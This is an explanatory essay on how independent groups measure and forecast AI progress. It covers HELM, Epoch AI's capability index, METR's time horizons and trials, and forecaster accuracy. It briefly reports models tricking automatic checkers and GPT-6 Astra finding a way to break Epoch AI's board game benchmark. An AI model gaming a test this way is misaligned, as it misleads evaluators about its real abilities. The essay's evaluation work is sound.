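HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) came closer to the repeated testing that universities seldom do. A 50-person team at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched it in 2022. Until then, developers had each chosen their own tests, and on average a model had results for only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core tasks. According to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*, the team raised that figure to 96.0% by running 30 models under the same conditions. The team intended to update the results continuously.

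For a time it worked. The team published every prompt and answer along with the software, so outsiders could check a score or add a test without starting again. Partners also helped to extend the project. According to 4o4 AI's *HELM Long Context*, the luxury goods group LVMH collaborated on a leaderboard for long documents, and Stanford's industrial affiliates programme funded it. An AI company, Arabic AI, helped to build the Arabic leaderboard, and Middle East AI News' *Stanford CRFM collabs with Arabic AI for HELM Arabic leaderboard* reported that the company's own model ranked first. That is a conflict of interest, but Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) made all the models' answers public, so sceptics can check the ranking.

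Stanford CRFM stopped adding results to its HELM leaderboards on 1 June 2026, so they will not include GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. Under the *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers fix bugs when they have time. The policy gives no reason for the change, though it says the maintainers lack "bandwidth" to support research collaborations.

Other university benchmarks became standards because companies took over the repeated testing. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago built SWE-bench from real faults in open-source software. Its tasks resemble work that companies pay for and a computer can mark them, so developers began running it on their own models and advertising the scores. OpenAI later worked with its creators on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human programmers had checked. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns*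 (2026) reports that scores on that version rose from 60% to nearly 100%, so it is nearly saturated. Chatbot Arena, which began at Berkeley, became a company. Both tests stayed in use, but their results became open to the selective reporting and commercial pressures that an independent assessor is supposed to avoid.

### What would more money change?

According to systems-analysis.ru, the original HELM evaluation required a modest $38,000 or so in fees for commercial models, plus 19,500 hours of processor time for the others. Today a single standard run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 costs about $26,000. Testing 50 models a year on one benchmark at that price would cost $1.3 million, which few research groups could afford from an ordinary grant, although most models would be cheaper to run.

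But a shortage of money is a poor explanation for much of the delay in academic papers. If the expense and labor of studies were causing the delay, more complex evaluations should have tested older models. Gabashvili found that, before journal processing, the median age of the models was almost the same, at 265.5 days in basic evaluations and 275 days in complex ones. This is only weak evidence, because the classification was rough and measured the complexity of the method, not its cost. But it is consistent with researchers having little reason to hurry.

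A university centre with several million dollars a year could fix much of this. It could pay for model use, post scores online within days and submit to journals later. Unlike a small non-profit, it would also have colleagues in medicine, law and statistics who could check whether a test resembles real work. Philanthropists or the government might fund it.

The centre would still need engineers and data managers in permanent posts, judged on whether the series was complete and accurate. Doctoral students could not fill these posts because they need papers of their own and leave after a few years. Universities can create such posts, as the AI Index suggests, but a centre staffed this way would work much like an independent non-profit on a campus. However large its budget, it would still need the developer's agreement to test a closed model before release or with the safeguards removed.

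## What can a non-profit measure without the companies' help?

Once a model is on sale, an assessor needs only an account to test it. Some information about the resources used to build models is also public, since chip makers report their sales, customs offices publish trade figures, and large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI and METR have based much of their published work on this kind of evidence.

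### One scale from many benchmarks

The tests of 2023 are saturated, and a model from that year would score close to zero on the hardest tests of 2026, so no single test is good for comparing old and new models. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method examiners use to compare pupils who sat papers of different difficulty.

Epoch AI assumes that each model has a single ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. It then expects the model to score

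1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

on that benchmark. This is the S-shaped curve that Chatbot Arena uses for its ratings, with a test in place of the opposing model. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how fast the score changes around that point.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a machine learning test, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a puzzle test, has a slope of 0.21.

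| Model's ability | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model has to gain about 35 points of ability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI, the steeper test, is better at separating models of similar ability, but it saturates sooner. According to the formula, a model with an ability of 169 should score 99.3% on ARC-AGI and one with 174 should score 99.8%, a difference too small to be useful.

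Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance. Epoch AI works them all out together from the scores, which it can do because many models have taken several of the same tests. In this invented example, three models have taken two tests:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | not tested | 73% |

Any such scale needs two fixed points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so this example uses 130 for the old model and 150 for the middle one. Given their scores on the easy test, that test has a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1. If the hard test has the same slope, the middle model's score of 27% means that the test is ten points above that model, at 160. The new model's score of 73% means that it is ten points above the hard test, at 170. The new model is therefore 40 points above the old one,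 although the two never took the same test.

An error in a linking score affects every model whose position depends on that link. If a poor test setup had lowered the middle model's score on the hard test to 20%, the same calculation would have put the new model at about 174. Such errors affect the real index less, because Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks and many models link them. Epoch AI also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, since a score of 99%, for example, shows that a model is well above a test's difficulty but shows little about how far above.

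In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, beating the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 170 and a slope of 0.1, these scores correspond to expected results of about 60% and 48% respectively. Epoch AI had estimated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain in roughly two months was about twice the trend rate. Later in November, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

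Progress on the index has been faster since late 2024, when developers began to sell models that reason before they answer. Bogaart and colleagues say AI's contributions to AI research may now be speeding up progress further, but they note that Fable's score is a single data point. Epoch AI also changed its statistics that autumn and can now attach a probability to a comparison. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, a difference that a simple ranking would hide.

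The meaning of the trend depends on whether the points are all the same size. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI has equal units, as the Celsius scale does, and that statements such as "this model was a big leap" need them. Epoch AI's points are equal in the narrow sense that, on any given benchmark, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor, e^α. But a rise from 160 to 170 need not be as large as one from 130 to 140 in usefulness, or in anything else people care about. Lewis's objection doesn't affect the order of the models. It applies more to the claim that progress has sped up, because a differently stretched scale could show a steady rise.

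A single number also hides differences between subjects. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score even if it is very good in its own field. Epoch AI also looked for acceleration in separate measures and found it in three, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have worked hard on both subjects, and models are easier to train on them because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in work where answers are harder to check.

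The index also inherits any faults in the 41 benchmarks. If a tenth of a test's questions have wrong answer keys, for example, even a perfect model will score about 90%, and the index will understate its ability. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI launched an auditing initiative called Benchmark Reviews (Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), whose reviewers label each benchmark as verified, flawed or lacking enough information to judge. Epoch AI had already examined OSWorld in 2025. That benchmark is supposed to test whether a model can operate a computer through its screen, but Epoch AI found that a model could do many of the tasks by typing commands instead. A high score was therefore weaker evidence of skill with screens and menus than it seemed. Epoch AI's own tests need the same scrutiny. Stewart reports that GPT-6 Astra found "a creative way to break" Epoch AI's board game benchmark.

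### Ability in hours of human work

METR's time horizon needs less explanation than an index point. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. The tasks are self-contained, come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have results that a program can check. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. This reduces the effect of one very slow attempt. For example, the geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

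METR then prepares the model by choosing a test setup and using a small set of practice tasks to fix failures unrelated to ability. Its staff run the model six times on each task in the main set and look for runs in which it tricked the checker. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures. If t is the time a person needs, the model's chance of success is

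1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. The model should then succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. METR (2026) also gives the general formula for any success rate p, which is h(1/p − 1)^(1/β). Many users would want a model that succeeds more often than half the time, and for this model the 80% horizon is only 30 minutes.

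The curve has the same shape as Epoch AI's when plotted against the logarithm of t. Epoch AI infers a test's difficulty from the models' scores, whereas METR measures it by timing people. METR's figures therefore have a meaning independent of AI models, but each new task costs far more to add.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, though people often misread it as how long the model works. When the model succeeds, it is typically several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes in its first set of estimates. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR's human times are those of a newcomer, such as a freelancer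 who has never seen the project, so someone who already knows the code would often need less time.

### From seven months to four

When METR introduced the method in March 2025, it found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives five of these estimates. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out later, is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

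| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

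The doubling time depends on the starting year. Over the whole period from 2019 it was still 196 days, or about seven months. From 2023 it was 131 days, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, and from 2024 it was 89 days. Under the old set of tasks, the doubling time was 165 days from 2023 and 109 days from 2024. Much of that change came from the choice of tasks, which lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%. METR says it had no rigid rule for selecting the tasks.

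Outside statisticians have also analysed the public data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human task times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain: counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the spread between individuals would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. If every human time were double the true value, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew with the length of the task, for instance because METR had given the harder tasks to faster people. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

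A doubling of the time horizon may also not represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between about two and 30 minutes, tasks barely get harder. A model that can do the three-minute tasks can do most of the half-hour ones, so moving from three minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

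Models crossed that easy stretch between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the rapid growth after 2023 may be an effect of the scale. The scale can't explain the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, which was all above that stretch. The horizon grew from one hour to more than five in nine months, a doubling every 3.7 months. Both estimates have wide intervals, but the recent pace is clearly faster than the earlier doubling time of seven months.

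### Running out of hard tasks

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR estimates a model's horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If a model succeeds on nearly every task, that length lies beyond most of the data, and the estimate depends on a handful of failures. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and had estimated the times for the rest.

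Small decisions about the analysis then start to matter. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. According to METR (2026), the correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%. It had less effect on older models, which still failed often enough to constrain the curve. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

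Longer tasks would help, but they are slow and expensive to make. Three human attempts at a 40-hour task take 120 hours of an expert's time. Thirty such tasks would take 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person, even if every attempt succeeded. At the recent pace, the best models' horizon would grow about 90-fold in two years, and more than ninefold even if the work took half as long. METR can finish sooner by hiring many people at once, but then it needs all the money up front.

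METR published a larger update in November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), drawing on MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than the original ones. The lengths of these very long tasks are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

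The update also included tasks that software can't grade. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether frontier models can automate AI research, and Stewart sums up the answer as "not yet".

These results limit what can be concluded from the headline figure. A model that can do a week of well-specified programming may still be unable to choose a worthwhile research question, and AI would need both abilities to run AI research, as some forecasts say it soon will. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new kind of test and said he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. But the tests that remain hard for models are also harder for outsiders to repeat, because human judges are slower than an automatic checker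 and another group of judges might disagree with METR's staff.

### A trial with working programmers

In early 2025, METR tried a more direct way to find out whether AI helps people do their jobs. It recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects and collected 246 real tasks from them, such as bugs they already meant to fix. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools, and it compared how long the two groups of tasks took. Because the same people worked under both conditions, differences in skill between users and non-users of AI could not explain the result.

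METR reported that tasks took the 16 programmers in its study 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected them to take 24% less time, and outside experts had predicted 38% to 39% less. The sample was small and the tools were from early 2025, so the result doesn't show how AI affects programmers now. But the error in the forecasts is still a reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate how much AI speeds up their own work, and companies' staff often supply such estimates.

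The trial is compatible with the one-hour horizon that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models the programmers used, though the two seem to conflict. The horizon compares the model with a newcomer, whereas these programmers had known their projects for years. They also had to produce code that their projects would accept, while a model in the horizon tests only has to pass an automatic check. METR has since found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole of their work.

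METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, but the design failed because developers held back some work they expected AI to speed up, not wanting to risk having to do it by hand (METR, 2026). Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time on five of them and make no difference to the others. AI would save her five hours out of 20, or 25%. If she submits only the five tasks that AI wouldn't speed up, the trial will show no time saved.

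Many developers had also begun to run several AI agents at once. If a programmer runs three agents side by side for three hours, on three tasks that would each take two hours by hand, the programmer finishes six hours' work in three. But the trial would record three hours for each task, a slowdown of 50%. The randomised trial, the strongest design available, became unworkable partly because the tools had become popular, and METR is now looking at other methods, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

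### Chips, power and prices

Epoch AI also tracks what goes into AI development, mostly from public evidence. Developers need specialised chips, so chip sales limit how much computation the industry can use. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. By Epoch AI's count, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

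Epoch AI also studies individual sites, using sources that don't require the companies to grant access, such as satellite images and building permits. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), it estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Sometimes the evidence is a mismatch between two public records. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia in the 15 months to June 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion worth leaving for China. The recorded prices, $80,000 to $150,000 per unit, were typical of AI servers and make ordinary office servers an unlikely explanation. Stewart describes the mismatch as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but acknowledges that it isn't proof, because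 two countries can record the same trade differently. Few officials in either country would have volunteered this information.

A non-profit can also track prices. Epoch AI's researchers David Roodman and Luke Emberson find that the price of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter over the past three years. At that rate, the price falls roughly 13-fold in a year, to about 8% (0.53^4) of what it was. Customers pay these prices, so they matter to anyone deciding whether to use AI. They are a less reliable guide to developers' own costs, since a company can sell at a loss to win customers or keep a large margin.

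Estimates of how many AI agents the available chips could run can be mistaken for forecasts of how many will be used. Jason Li, a researcher at Epoch AI, calculates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million agents based on frontier models at the same time. Running nonstop, they would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. Stewart notes that nobody knows whether there will be enough demand for that many agents. Their hours are equivalent to human hours only if the agents can do the work.

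### What stays inside the companies

All of these methods start from something a company has sold, built or bought. They can't measure a model before its release. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, explains how the index could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress, including one that began when AI started to automate AI research. But such an acceleration would appear first in models that only the developer's staff can use. If the company released them six months later, the index would show the acceleration six months late, and if it never released them, the index might miss it. METR needed special access from each company to study the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in 2026, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

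Outsiders can't inspect training data either. Held-out problems guard against contamination, but outsiders still can't check whether published problems were in the data, or whether the developer trained the model on thousands of similar tasks. They can use chip sales to estimate the most computation a company could have used, but not to find out what it trained on.

Companies' internal use of AI may be the most serious gap, because that is where benchmarks can be compared with daily work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes this comparison using figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI work inside their companies. Naam converted the models' scores on Epoch AI's index into METR-style horizons at 80% reliability. These horizons were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also finds that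 OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

The ratios are rough because Naam's horizons are converted from another scale, not measured by METR, and some of the tasks that employees set may have been impossible. Yet even if the conversion were three times too generous, the gap would still be more than tenfold. METR's own caveats also give reason to expect a gap. Its tasks are tidier than most jobs, and METR (2026) notes that all of them are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require collaboration. A constant gap would not change the doubling time, so the horizon would be a poor guide only to present abilities. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is a more serious problem, but it rests on a few months of data from one company.

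Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the companies decide what to publish about their own work. Naam could use little from Anthropic, which has released less detail than OpenAI. METR got inside access at Anthropic to estimate how much AI speeds up research there, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

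## How well do independent forecasters predict AI progress?

Laws and power stations take years to plan, so planners need forecasts of AI progress as well as measurements of it. Independent forecasters have often predicted benchmark scores a year ahead fairly closely. Over longer periods, most of them expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Nobody can yet score their forecasts of when AI will outperform people at nearly all work, which get the most attention.

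### Four ways to make a forecast

The simplest method is to extend a past trend. Epoch AI did this in 2025 to project FrontierMath scores up to 2030, and discusses the results in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumes that METR's time horizons will keep doubling every 170 days. After about four years, or 8.6 doublings, models would then complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. At the doubling time of 3.6 months in METR's newer results, the same growth would take about two years and seven months.

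Forecasters also have to choose whether to extrapolate by percentage points or by growth rate. Suppose the best score on a hard test rises from 2% to 4% in a year. Adding two points a year gives 10% three years later, while doubling every year gives 32%. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) lists thinking in percentage points as one reason his early forecasts were too low.

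The AI Futures Project writes scenarios and builds mathematical models. Its scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, describes in detail how AI might progress through 2027 and includes numerical predictions. Its timeline model estimates when AI will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that this method has "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need.

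They now prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they take the excess over 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate. If U₀ is today's uplift and d is the doubling time, the uplift after a time t is

1 + (U₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

If AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast today, and the gain over their unaided speed doubled every six months, they would be 2 times as fast after six months and 33 times as fast after three years. These results depend on the starting estimate, and METR's trial with working programmers showed that people can badly misjudge their own speed-up.

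The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters for probabilities every month as part of its three-year Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Superforecasters are people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Metaculus combines the probabilities that visitors enter on its website and also hires professional forecasters. Sentinel is a team of forecasters that watches for large-scale risks.

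### How to score a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

In March 2025, 14 forecasters answered Metaculus' *Will an LLM solve 40% of FrontierMath questions* (2025), together giving an 18% chance that a model would do so by 15 May. No model did, so their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.18², or 0.03. If one had, the score would have been 0.82², or 0.67.

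The formula rewards honesty. Someone who believes that the chance is q but announces p should expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The last term is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who believes 18% but says 50% to raise the alarm adds 0.32², or about 0.10, to her expected score.

Averaging several people's forecasts also improves the score. Suppose three people say 10%, 30% and 80%, and the event happens. Their scores are 0.81, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.45. Their average forecast of 40% gets a better (lower) score of 0.36. Whether or not the event happens, the average forecast's score is lower than the average of the individual scores by the variance of the forecasts, here 0.09. Averaging gains nothing if everyone gives the same forecast.

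One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Over many questions, the events that a good forecaster rates at 10% should happen about 10% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a test of this on about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

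### Why long-range forecasts resist scoring

Long-range forecasts take years to check, and a distant deadline can also hide a large error in timing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If the solution is confirmed, the forecast will get a respectable Brier score of 0.16, even though the solution came about 14 years before the deadline. The institute also asked about 2027 and 2030, according to its article *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, and those answers will better show how well the experts judged the timing.

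Many long-range questions also lack a clear test. *FutureEval Spring Results* includes an easy case, in which Metaculus asked for the average US petrol price in April 2026 and settled the question with a government figure, $4.103 a gallon, but no agency publishes a date for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports a joint survey with the institute about faster AI progress. The survey used a hypothetical panel of experts as the judge because no single benchmark could compare models fairly over the whole period.

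LEAP used panelists' judgments to measure progress, which led to a reporting error. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and it first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. But a forecaster who answers 60% for "slow" may be certain that the outcome will be a borderline case in which 60% of panelists choose "slow", rather than believe that the slow scenario has a 60% chance of happening. Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out the error, and the institute corrected both the post and the report.

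Even a numerical test can change after people make forecasts about it. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of FrontierMath problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that an update in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. A forecast from 2025 and a score from late 2026 therefore refer to different versions of the test, and some of the rise in scores may come from the corrections.

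Forecasts of human extinction are the extreme case, because nobody would be left to score a correct one. A forecaster who gives extinction a high probability can therefore only lose points.

### What happened to the forecasts of 2022

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known outcomes. The AI outcomes included scores on three benchmarks and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

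| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A forecast of 2.3% for the gold medal has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts' forecast of 8.6% has a score of 0.84. The four results are weaker evidence than four separate surprises would be, because the same general progress in AI raised all of them.

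The forecasters underestimated some technologies but overestimated carbon capture. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

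### Newer forecasts, similar errors

In late 2025, LEAP's median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The test was small, and a reader of the post noted that GPT-5.2 reached that score by solving five problems.

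The next spring, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters to predict the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The record was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

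Todd, who is on the panel, lists more underestimates. He predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts, but the best score had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

These early results may make the panel look more pessimistic than the final scores will. Events can prove a December forecast too low as early as May, but they can't prove it too high until December. Todd thinks his own revenue forecast of $225 billion may be too high.

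A survey about 2025 avoids this problem because its questions ran to the end of the year. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts from 421 people, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with what happened.

| Benchmark | Best score at first | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
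| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Some of this accuracy may reflect news that arrived while the survey was open. OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record to 24%, and the organisers updated their reference figures several weeks after launch. A model passed the 40% mark on FrontierMath within about seven months of the deadline in the Metaculus question.

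The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that numerical measures of AI had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the figure to about 75% in July 2026. *AI 2027* therefore overestimated the pace of progress, which most other forecasts underestimated. However, it underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

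### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have become both later and earlier over time. According to FutureSearch, which worked on the original forecast, two of the scenario's authors pushed back their median dates for an AI better than the best human coders during 2025, to 2029 and about 2032. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

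The next large change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They forecast when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI, a point they call the Superhuman AI Researcher. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given even odds of reaching it before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

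The forecasters' most important evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI progress was running at about twice its historical rate. From this, they calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. They then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

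| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the timeline model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

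The agreement between these dates is weaker support than it appears, because the methods share much of their evidence. Each method relies on METR's estimate, Anthropic's figures or what staff say about their own work. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates are too early.

The last method has another weakness. If the model gave a result a very low probability, that is a reason to distrust the model, but also to check the result. METR would not have been surprised by any overall pace between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. At the low end, AI's own contribution would be about 1.2-fold, far less than the 1.7-fold that the forecasters used to select their runs. The forecasters published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they acknowledged that the modelling might contain errors.

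Later that month, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. It connects such early dates with AI speeding up research, which could set off a self-reinforcing loop.

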